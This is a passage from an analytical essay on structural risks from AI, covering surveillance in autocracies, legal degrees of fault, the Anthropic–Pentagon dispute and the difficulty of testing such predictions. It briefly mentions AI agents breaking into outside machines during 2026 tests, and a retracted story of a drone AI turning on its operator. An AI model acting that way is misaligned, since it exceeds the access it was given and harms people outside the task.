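Elections also became less free and fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese systems during unrest. Buying American systems was associated with a similar but less certain decline. This doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, since a government tightening its control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Beraja and colleagues favour this explanation, and found that such governments also import more Chinese weapons during unrest.

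Governments have continued to buy AI surveillance systems since the period covered by those studies. According to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, a March 2026 study found that at least 11 African governments had spent a combined total of more than \$2 billion on AI surveillance for cities, and that Chinese companies and banks had supplied or financed much of it. Mauritius, which has a long record of competitive elections, spent \$456 million, almost as much as Nigeria.

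### False alarms

Finding future opponents is much harder than recognising known ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, ask readers to imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It would find about ten threats and wrongly flag about

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 people

Only one alert in a thousand would be correct. As in the search for submarines, a less sensitive system would miss real targets, but here pursuing every alert would anger thousands of innocent people. Citizens also learn to avoid detection, and local officials falsify data to please their superiors. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can't remove this dilemma.

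The arithmetic is right, but false alarms may restrain a government less than this argument suggests. A second, independent check that was also 99% accurate would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to 100. Real checks often share the same faulty data, so the gain would be smaller, but AI makes extra checks cheap. A ruler may also see some value in false alarms because they frighten innocent people.

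The problem largely disappears when police compare faces only with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces this way and reported ten false alerts and 962 arrests. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for identifying people whom the state already has on file. That is enough to punish known activists or identify people after a protest. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*, police in India recently used camera vans with facial recognition to scan crowds at youth protests, and activists have challenged this in court.

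### Language models as censors

The data in *AI-tocracy* end before language models became widely available. Older censorship software searches for forbidden words, so people evade it with jokes and coded phrases, which a language model can often interpret. In March 2025 TechCrunch, a technology news site, described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a model to flag sensitive posts. One was an old saying about monkeys scattering when a tree falls, which hints that power doesn't last but contains no forbidden word. TechCrunch didn't establish who had built the system.

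Language models also make censorship much cheaper. In the hacking tests described earlier, DeepSeek V4-Pro processed 100 million tokens, the equivalent of 500,000 posts of 200 tokens each, for \$1.19. Even if new posts cost ten times as much to process, the total would be about \$12. A person who spent five seconds on each post would need almost 700 hours.

There is also some evidence that language models have been used to monitor people. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users had ChatGPT fix code for a social media monitoring tool. The users' promotional material described sending reports on protests abroad to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) covers a later case in which Anthropic disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that had misused Claude.

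These disclosures can't show how common such work is, because American companies can only see what happens on their own services, and Chinese agencies can run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers. The evidence shows that people working for or close to the Chinese state want to use language models for surveillance. *AI-tocracy* measured whether facial recognition reduces dissent, but no study has yet done this for language models.

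### Protests and the survival of regimes

Even if AI reduces local unrest, it may not keep the Chinese Communist Party in power longer. Many Chinese protests don't threaten the party. Workers led more than half of those that Freedom House, an American democracy organisation, recorded in late 2025, and many were demanding unpaid wages. Such protests can help the central government by showing it which local officials are failing. If AI suppresses them, leaders may learn about problems too late.

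National protest counts are also hard to interpret. Freedom House counted 5,343 acts of dissent in China in 2025, up 44% from 2024, according to *Protests, censorship increase as labor disputes over unpaid wages reach new peak*, a summary of its figures. Surveillance therefore didn't stop protests from increasing, although there might have been more without it. In the second quarter of 2026 the count was 45% lower than a year earlier, but Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* also describes much heavier censorship. Freedom House had already found that censors or others had deleted two-thirds of a sample of 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. If 1,500 protests took place in each of the two quarters, but monitors found 60% of them in 2025 and only 33% in 2026, the count would still fall by 45%.

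Fear can also hide how unpopular a government is. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million, and the government still collapsed that year. Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but they did not prevent a huge uprising in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by killing protesters, possibly more than 30,000 of them.

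Insiders are a greater danger to most dictators than protesters are. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 in coups, while popular uprisings removed only 32. Facial recognition in the streets does little to stop a general who is already allowed into the palace. Monitoring officials' messages might do more, and so might the autonomous weapons that Dafoe feared, but the studies of police purchases don't measure the effects of either.

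The export study provides the most direct test of durability. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time. Governments that buy more may also be more determined to stay in power.

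According to Freedom House, freedom declined worldwide every year from 2006 to 2024. The decline began long before facial recognition became cheap and accurate, so other causes must have started it. AI may have contributed later, but the trend alone doesn't show whether it did.

### Misuse or structure

Repression fits the ordinary meaning of misuse, since someone chooses whom to watch and what to do to them. In 2022, for example, officials in the Chinese province of Henan turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. No competitor forced the officials to do this. The export data also support this view. Established democracies could buy the same Chinese systems but didn't buy more after unrest, so lower prices alone don't make a government repressive.

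The structural argument is that AI makes surveillance cheaper and less labour-intensive, which tempts many governments at once. A ruler who once needed thousands of loyal informants may now need only a contract and a few technicians. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) stresses that such technology can support authoritarian practices under any type of government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that market forces drive the cycle described in *AI-tocracy* without deliberate coordination, as governments pay for tools of control and companies improve them to win more sales.

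The result of the replacement test depends on the level of government. Chinese prefectures responded to unrest in similar ways, so replacing one local police chief would probably change little, but replacing the national leadership with one that had to win free elections might change a great deal. Repression is therefore best described as misuse that structural changes make easier and more common. Calling it structural would be misleading if that implied that nobody, including the officials in Henan, was at fault.

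Loss of privacy is a much better example of structural risk. An app developer may sell location data because it needs the income and rival apps are free. A broker combines the data with other records, and a police force buys the combined data to find a missing child. None of them means any harm, and if one refused, another would probably take its place. Yet together they create a searchable record of where millions of people have been, which a less scrupulous government could inherit. Punishing a corrupt official wouldn't remove that record, but a law requiring a warrant to buy or search it would bind even well-meaning agencies.

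## Who made the decisions in each case

The app developer, data broker and police force that together create a record of people's movements may all mean well, but any of them could still be at fault, because people can be to blame for harm they never wanted. A culpable actor is an identifiable person or body that chose a harmful course, knew or should have known the danger, and could have chosen otherwise.

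An actor can be culpable for a harm even if the replacement test shows that anyone else in the same post would have done much the same.

### Degrees of fault

A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five degrees that lawyers distinguish: intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence and accident. Suppose a factory's waste kills the fish in a river. The owner acted with intent if the aim was to ruin a fishing business downstream. If the owner only wanted to save money but knew the fish would die, the deaths were a known side effect. An owner who knew there was a serious chance the fish would die was reckless, and one who never considered the risk but should have was negligent. The deaths were an accident only if nobody could have been expected to know that the waste was poisonous.

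The owner is malicious only in the case of intent but at fault in every case except the pure accident. American criminal law makes similar distinctions. Under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced many states' laws since 1962, a person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Whether a risk is justifiable depends partly on what it would cost to avoid. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

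B < P × L

Suppose a month of extra tests costs a company \$2 million and would remove a 1% chance of a \$1 billion loss. The expected loss is \$10 million, so skipping the tests is negligent. If a rival would also take \$20 million of the company's profits during that month, the tests would cost the company \$22 million, more than the expected loss. But society doesn't lose most of that extra \$20 million, because the rival gains it. Competition can therefore make it profitable to skip the tests even when doing so is still negligent.

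Doing what everyone else does is not a complete defence either. In 1932 Hand ruled against the owner of two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The crews had missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So a manager may be negligent even if any replacement would have done the same.

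AI can make fault harder to trace. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system sends out other AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user can say the instruction was harmless. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine what the system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence of how careful its developers and users were. Their approach would suit the break-ins during AI tests in 2026, in which no person chose the targets but people connected the test machines to the internet.

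### Whether "accident" and "structural" excuse people

In the 2023 post, David Krueger objected to the word "accident" partly because he thought it absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He thought "misuse" was no better, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit, which the law usually classes as recklessness.

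Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that when a company has released a product, "accident" can instead suggest that the company is at fault. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that suggested no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" often described reality better. He worried that without the word, people would conclude that developers only had to be more careful.

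Both "structural" and "accident" can mislead readers about blame. A diagram in the 2025 DeepMind safety plan, which Shah co-wrote, uses "structural" to mean that no one is at fault, and readers who take it literally could excuse Uber's managers. But calling something an accident doesn't reliably shield people from blame. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame.

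Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked beyond the last person in the chain of causes because including earlier causes gives governments more places to intervene. Their argument doesn't require governments to stop punishing that last person.

According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new part of the 737 MAX's control system. Boeing told regulators that the system's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety, and didn't tell pilots about important differences. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that its employees had deceived the US aviation regulator, though a jury later acquitted the one employee prosecutors charged.

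A court can hold Boeing responsible while Congress gives the regulator more engineers of its own. If fear of punishment halved the number of dangerous designs and a stronger regulator caught half of the rest, a quarter of the original risk would remain. Kroll and colleagues also found that people had known about the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger and Bhopal but hadn't acted on them, for social, political and economic reasons. Although those reasons explain why people didn't act, disasters caused by known hazards aren't pure accidents.

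### Decision makers in the nine examples

The table applies these ideas to each example. The last column is a judgement based on how others in similar positions behaved.

| Example | Who decided | What they knew | What else they could have done | Would a replacement probably have acted alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure nuclear forces | China's leaders, who ordered the new silos | American sensors and precision weapons were improving | Join arms control talks | Probably on the build-up, less clearly on launch on warning |
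| Cyber conflict | Governments that break into rivals' networks | Victims may mistake spying for preparation for attack | Spy on ministries but stay out of power and water systems | Probably on spying, less clearly on power grids |
| Monopoly | Google's executives, in the case of search | Being the default was worth billions of dollars a year | Compete without exclusive deals | Probably, until a court intervened |
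| Job losses | Thousands of employers | Their own hiring plans, but not the total effect | Keep training junior staff at a higher cost | Yes, in most competitive industries |
| Lost privacy | App developers, data brokers and government buyers | Records of people's movements are sensitive | Collect less data, or get a warrant before buying it | Yes for most sellers, but agencies depend on the law |
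| Safety sacrificed to competition | Managers of Uber's self-driving unit | Some operators used their phones while the car was moving | Keep two people in each car | Not necessarily, since Cruise kept two |
| Military autonomy | Commanders and defence officials | Software sometimes picks the wrong target | Insist on slower human checks | Probably in Ukraine, because of jamming, but not clearly in Gaza |
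| AI race between states | American and Chinese leaders | Researchers had warned that a race could weaken safety | Negotiate limits that bind both countries | Probably on chip controls, but not on Biden's safety order |
| Stronger authoritarian rule | National leaders and police | The systems track critics as well as criminals | Deal with the grievances behind the protests | Probably for a local police chief, but not for an elected government |

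American AI policy offers an unusually direct test of whether a different decision-maker would decide differently, because voters replaced the president. Trump faced the same rival as Biden and broadly kept the limits on China's access to chips, but he revoked Biden's safety order, which had required safety reports.

The degree of fault varies widely between the cases. Officials in Henan deliberately turned depositors' health codes red. A government that keeps access to a rival's power grid knows this may cause alarm, so it is reckless if it has no good reason to do so. Uber's managers look at least negligent in the everyday sense, whatever prosecutors could prove. So do the people who acted on a chatbot's unchecked claim about a Chinese ship.

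Job losses come closest to a harm without a culpable actor. An accounting firm that hires fewer juniors knows it is doing so, but it has no general duty to hire them, and it can't see the combined effect of all firms' decisions. A government can see that effect, so it has more responsibility for helping the people who lose out.

The developers of the most capable models can hardly claim ignorance, because they describe catastrophic risks in their own safety frameworks, and Anthropic also explains in its framework why it withdrew a promise to pause. If one of these models caused a disaster of a kind its developer had described, the argument would be about whether the risk was justified, and the developer would probably say that a less careful rival would have built the model anyway. Two refusals to do military work offer some evidence on how often such claims are true.

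### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest the following spring, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

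Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, became its best-known contractor, and in May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to \$480 million for Maven's software. Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had also won related work, worth about \$50 million, after Google left. It is hard to say whether Google's refusal delayed the programme, because nobody outside the Pentagon knows how fast it would have moved with Google's engineers.

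In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons less than seven years after making it, and two of its leaders cited global competition for leadership in AI. That July, the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

The case supports the replacement test for the programme as a whole, since the Pentagon found other companies willing to do the work. It also shows that Google had a real choice in 2018, though one that involved fairly little money. Reports put Google's initial share of the contract at about \$9 million, less than 0.01% of its parent company's 2017 revenue.

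### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal in 2026 was much more expensive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

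Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The limits on these uses existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to work without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use a defence production law to force it to comply. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

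The Pentagon then began working to replace Claude. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

Government records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) show that the military wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". A military user might want this because commercial chatbots reject ordinary questions about weapons, so the phrase doesn't show that OpenAI accepted the uses Anthropic had ruled out. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his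 staff.

Two courts have reached different results because Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the narrower law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

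On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" required deliberate subversion and deceit, which an openly stated contract term does not involve.

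On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now, the designation under the broader law stands.

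### How much one refusal changes

The Pentagon found willing suppliers after both refusals, but the effect of a refusal also depends on how many good alternatives exist. Suppose four companies could do a job and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. The Pentagon finds at least one supplier with a probability of

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

If one of the four is certain to refuse, the probability falls only to 87.5%. If only two companies could do the job, one certain refusal would cut the probability from 75% to 50%. A refusal therefore matters more in a concentrated market, or when one company's product is much better than the rest.

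Claude doesn't seem to have been easy to replace. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and his threat to compel Anthropic made little sense if another model could do the same work. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a risk, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The Pentagon was still testing replacements three months later. The refusal probably caused some delay and inconvenience, though it didn't keep AI out of the military.

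Nobody has shown publicly whether the refusal prevented either of the two uses that Anthropic ruled out. There appears to be no public evidence that the Pentagon has used a rival's model for them. The case is better evidence about the market for military AI than about the harm, because it is easier to see that a supplier has been replaced than that a safeguard has.

A refusal can also change what the next company does. Bot Mutiny reports that Henderson warned the ruling would let Hegseth label Anthropic's replacement a security threat too if it rejected his terms. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A rival's board now has a stronger reason to accept the Pentagon's terms than it had in January, so punishing one company makes the remaining ones more alike. A final court victory for Anthropic would weaken that effect.

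### Companies and states that chose differently

The opposite of the replacement test is to look for others who faced similar pressure and behaved differently. If some did, the pressure didn't determine the choice. Cruise kept two people in its test cars when Uber cut back to one. Established democracies bought AI surveillance systems, but they didn't buy more of the Chinese ones after unrest, as autocracies did. Anthropic held to its two restrictions while its competitors made deals.

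This evidence is weaker if the exception was under less pressure. Google could easily afford to lose Maven. Anthropic had a large commercial business, and its reputation for safety helps it attract customers and staff, so giving in would have hurt it too. But it risked far more than a single contract, which makes it a better example of choice than Google. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, so some people at its rivals would have liked their own companies to choose differently.

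Anthropic's refusal supports both tests, since it shows that a company could say no and that the Pentagon could go elsewhere. These findings are compatible because the freedom to choose bears on blame, while the replacement test concerns how much a choice affects the outcome. If ten people shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway, but all ten are still responsible.

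The case is harder when refusing makes things worse. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Someone who cares only about results would tell George to take the job and work slowly.

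AI developers use a version of the second argument when they say that careful companies should stay at the frontier. The argument is serious, but it depends on facts that the person making it has a motive to misjudge. It holds for George only if he is more careful than his replacement and stays that way after years in the job. A company can support its claim to be careful by taking on burdens that its rivals avoid, as OpenAI did with its new monitoring.

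### Responsibility for building the structure

The Pentagon's terms were an outside pressure on Anthropic, but Hegseth chose them. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon hadn't always needed such terms. While both restrictions were in force, it had given Anthropic a top secret security clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to \$200 million. Replacing one supplier might therefore change little, but a defence secretary who kept the earlier terms would have removed the pressure on every supplier.

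Politicians can also create pressure by competing to have the weakest rules. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and criticised California's regulation. Ducey helped create the conditions in which nobody outside Uber checked how it supervised its operators, though he did not cause the crash in Tempe in the way that a distracted operator did.

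Companies help shape the structure by lobbying. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had pressed the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law while Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political group with more than \$100 million to spend on candidates who favoured lighter rules. A company that fights a rule that would bind all its competitors has a weaker excuse if it later says competition forced it to cut corners. Companies can also choose to support such rules, as Anthropic did publicly with California's 2025 safety law.

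Blame for lobbying is more often political or moral than legal. In 1961 the US Supreme Court ruled that railway companies had not broken antitrust law by campaigning for laws that would hurt their trucking competitors, even though that was their aim. It is also hard to show that lobbying changed a law. Governor Newsom gave reasons other than lobbying for his veto of SB 1047, and if one company had not lobbied, a trade association could have made the same case.

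A government can also fail to build the capacity to regulate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest obstacle to changing incentives within a country was usually that regulators lacked money and expertise. Legislators decide how much of both to provide, so an underfunded agency is the result of their votes, even if those it regulates take its limits for granted.

Nobody chose some parts of the structure, such as the tens of billions of dollars it costs to build a chip factory. Other parts are the unintended result of sensible decisions. Congress passed the first federal antitrust law in 1890 to break up cartels, and its members couldn't have known that the law would one day make it risky for AI companies to agree on a pause. On the legal scale, that effect was an accident. Today's legislators have heard about the problem from the companies, so if they leave the law unclear and a disaster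 follows, they won't be able to say they couldn't have known.

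## Why these predictions are hard to confirm or refute

Several of the 2019 examples are hard to judge because they concern rare or secret events, or are worded so broadly that almost any bad news would seem to confirm them. This makes it harder to blame legislators for ignoring such warnings.

### Missing dates and thresholds

Zwetsloot and Dafoe linked AI to monopolistic markets "if AI leads to increasing returns to scale". They didn't say when this might happen or how concentrated a market would have to be to count. In 2026, people can cite AI chips as evidence for the prediction and cloud computing as evidence against it. Even official thresholds change, as the US threshold for a highly concentrated market did in 2023.

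The claim is also hard to refute because it is conditional. If AI never brings increasing returns, a competitive market doesn't make the claim false. Evidence can't count against it until someone adds the missing details.

### Several causes at once

Historians still disagree about how much railways contributed to the First World War, even though more than a century has passed and most of the archives are open. More evidence may not settle such a question if the causes strengthen each other.

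Suppose the annual risk of war between two nuclear powers is 1% with neither AI nor a territorial dispute, 2% with either one, and 6% with both. AI would then add four percentage points to the risk during a dispute but only one otherwise, so there is no single correct figure for its share of the blame if a war follows.

### Secrecy

For decades, most experts thought a country could easily keep its submarines and mobile missiles safe from attack. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) found that the United States had tracked such weapons during and after the Cold War far more successfully than those experts believed. A reviewer for the online security studies forum ISSF took this to mean that poor intelligence was no obstacle to a first strike. Someone who read only public studies in 1980 would therefore have thought Soviet forces safer than they were, and public studies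 of AI could be wrong in the same way.

Secrecy also makes false stories hard to check. Kilian recounts how a US Air Force colonel told a conference in May 2023 that an AI drone had turned on its own operator in a simulation. The story spread widely before the Air Force said the next day that it was a "thought experiment". If the Air Force had refused to comment, outsiders might still be citing the story as evidence.

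Real incidents can take months to become public. The false intelligence about a Chinese ship circulated in the spring of 2026, but the public learned of it only in September, when Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Nobody outside government knows how many similar mistakes are still secret.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

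In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Either government could then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the group's work helps inform official talks. The same month, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If that channel stops a false alarm from becoming a war, the warning will have been useful, but it may look exaggerated because no war happened.

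Researchers can sometimes estimate a harm that a warning prevented. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty restricting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as an example of successful cooperation. In 2009, scientists led by Paul Newman of NASA calculated that without such limits the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. They could do this because chemists understand the reactions well, but nobody has an equally reliable model of how leaders behave in a nuclear crisis.

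Ending a precaution can also provide evidence of whether it worked. The 2019 article's other example was the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences, from which the United States withdrew in 2002. In 2018, Putin presented new weapons as a response to American missile defences. This suggests that the treaty had discouraged such weapons, although he may have wanted them anyway.

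### When every outcome seems to fit

The 2019 examples include both monopoly and competition that leads companies to sacrifice safety. If one company wins the AI market, it may abuse its power, and if several remain close competitors, they may rush their tests. Both dangers are real possibilities, but counting either outcome as a success for the theory makes it impossible to refute.

Broad definitions of structural risk are useful for finding possible harms, but they also make it easier to treat every harm found as confirmation. Kilian includes effects on trust, social cohesion and human choice, as well as on war. Shah and colleagues called structural risks "a much bigger category" than the others and gave their main driver as "Incentives, culture, etc.", which covers most human failings. Clarke and Whittlestone accepted in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that the term could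 be reserved for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but noted that its boundaries would then be vague.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies may be predisposed to drift towards failure, and can do so even if they complete every safety process, because the drift works through those processes. This claim is particularly hard to refute because a skipped test would support it, but a completed one wouldn't count against it. The paper draws the pattern from three technological disasters, which can't show how many other organisations had the same pattern and never failed.

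Pilditch (2024) warned in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that the links between structural risks can camouflage them. His example is organisations that use language models to plan policy or strategy. The problems are so complex that users can't easily spot a bad answer, so they trust the model more and check it less. This could well happen, but if camouflage explains every lack of evidence, no evidence can count against the theory. Parts of Pilditch's argument are easier to test. Researchers could give people and models the same forecasting questions, wait for the outcomes, and see whether the users' trust matched the models' accuracy.

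### Seven years without a nuclear war

Seven full years passed between February 2019 and February 2026 without a nuclear war. This says surprisingly little about the risk. If the chance of war is p in every year, and the years are independent, the probability of seven quiet years is (1 − p)⁷. By the usual 95% standard, the record rules out any value of p that would make this probability less than 5%. The limit is

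p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 35%

Seven years without a nuclear attack can't rule out an annual risk as high as 30%. Counting all 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki lowers the upper limit on that risk to about 3.6%, but most of those years came before modern AI, so this figure doesn't measure how AI has changed the risk.

Now suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI has left the annual risk at 1% or doubled it to 2%. After seven quiet years, the probability that AI doubled the risk is

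0.98⁷ / (0.98⁷ + 0.99⁷) ≈ 0.868 / (0.868 + 0.932) ≈ 48%

The person has learned almost nothing from seven years without a nuclear war. It would take about 290 such years to lower the probability they give to the higher risk to 5%. Even a nuclear war during the seven years would have raised that probability only to about 66%, because a war could also have happened at the lower risk.

Near misses are more common than wars, so they provide more data. Suppose serious ones happen once every five years on average without AI, and there is a 50% chance that AI doubles that rate. Three in seven years would raise that chance to about 66%, and five would raise it to 89%. But people disagree about which near misses are serious. Biddle wrote that the mistake about the Chinese ship could have led to human extinction, while others might not call it serious. Journalists may also be more likely to report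 a mistake if AI was involved, which would raise the count even if such mistakes were no more frequent.

### Why the economic examples are easier to test

AI's effects on workers and companies are easier to detect than its effect on the risk of nuclear war, because there are millions of workers and companies but only one world. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of closing in a year, and AI raises the chance to 2% for another 1,000. If new companies replace those that close, about 70 companies in the first group and 140 in the second will close over seven years. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

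Payroll data also arrive every month and allow comparisons between workers whom AI affects more and less. Economists used these data to find the employment gap among young Americans and to check whether interest rates explained it. Chinese police contracts allowed similar comparisons because unrest and purchases varied between prefectures.

However, a large number of workers can make estimates seem more precise than they are. Millions of people may work in only a few hundred occupations, and a slump in software affects all programmers at once. This is one reason the American estimates have margins of error of several percentage points despite the huge sample. Other economic examples have less data, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models and loss of privacy has no standard measure comparable to a payroll count.

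### When different kinds of evidence disagree

Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely for decades, while the Chinese studies in Stanciuc express fear that American AI will help find China's missiles. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also told the *New York Times* that the risks are a serious concern there. Averaging these views into a moderate danger would be a mistake, because Sanchez assessed what AI can do to submarines, while the Chinese researchers described what they fear, mostly without limiting themselves to submarines.

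Fear can still be indirect evidence about capability. Chinese officials may have intelligence about American sensors that outside scholars lack, and Long and Green's history shows that this could matter. But the fear may also be mistaken or exaggerated. Believers in the 2019 example should therefore decide in advance whether they are claiming that submarines are exposed or only that their owners fear they are. Otherwise they could count either outcome as confirmation.

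### What 272 experts thought

When direct evidence is thin, researchers often ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three.

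The study covered 24 risks, and each expert estimated the severity only of those they said they knew well. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, losses above \$100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. The table shows the average chance they gave that level for the risks closest to the 2019 examples.

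| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | No new precautions | Practical, affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | over 10% | 11% |

The experts thought precautions would more than halve the danger from competition but reduce the danger from concentrated power by less. One participant explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The contrast is tentative because partly different groups rated the two risks and the margins of error are about five to seven points.

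"Catastrophic" may also mean less than it seems. American employees earn roughly \$15 trillion a year, so a 1% fall in their pay would exceed \$100 billion, which would be painful, but few people would call it a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have pictured different harms when they answered.

They also caution that specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Only 20% of the 826 people they invited through trackable channels completed the survey, and worried people may have been more willing to take part.

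A deeper problem is that many of these experts know the same arguments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave published the 2018 warning about an AI race together. Ó hÉigeartaigh is also a co-author of the study, and Saeri and colleagues thank Cave for participating. Experts won't necessarily repeat what they once wrote, but if most of a panel learned about racing from the same few papers, its agreement may show only that those papers are well known.

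Statisticians can estimate how much shared influences matter. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, a panel of n experts is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

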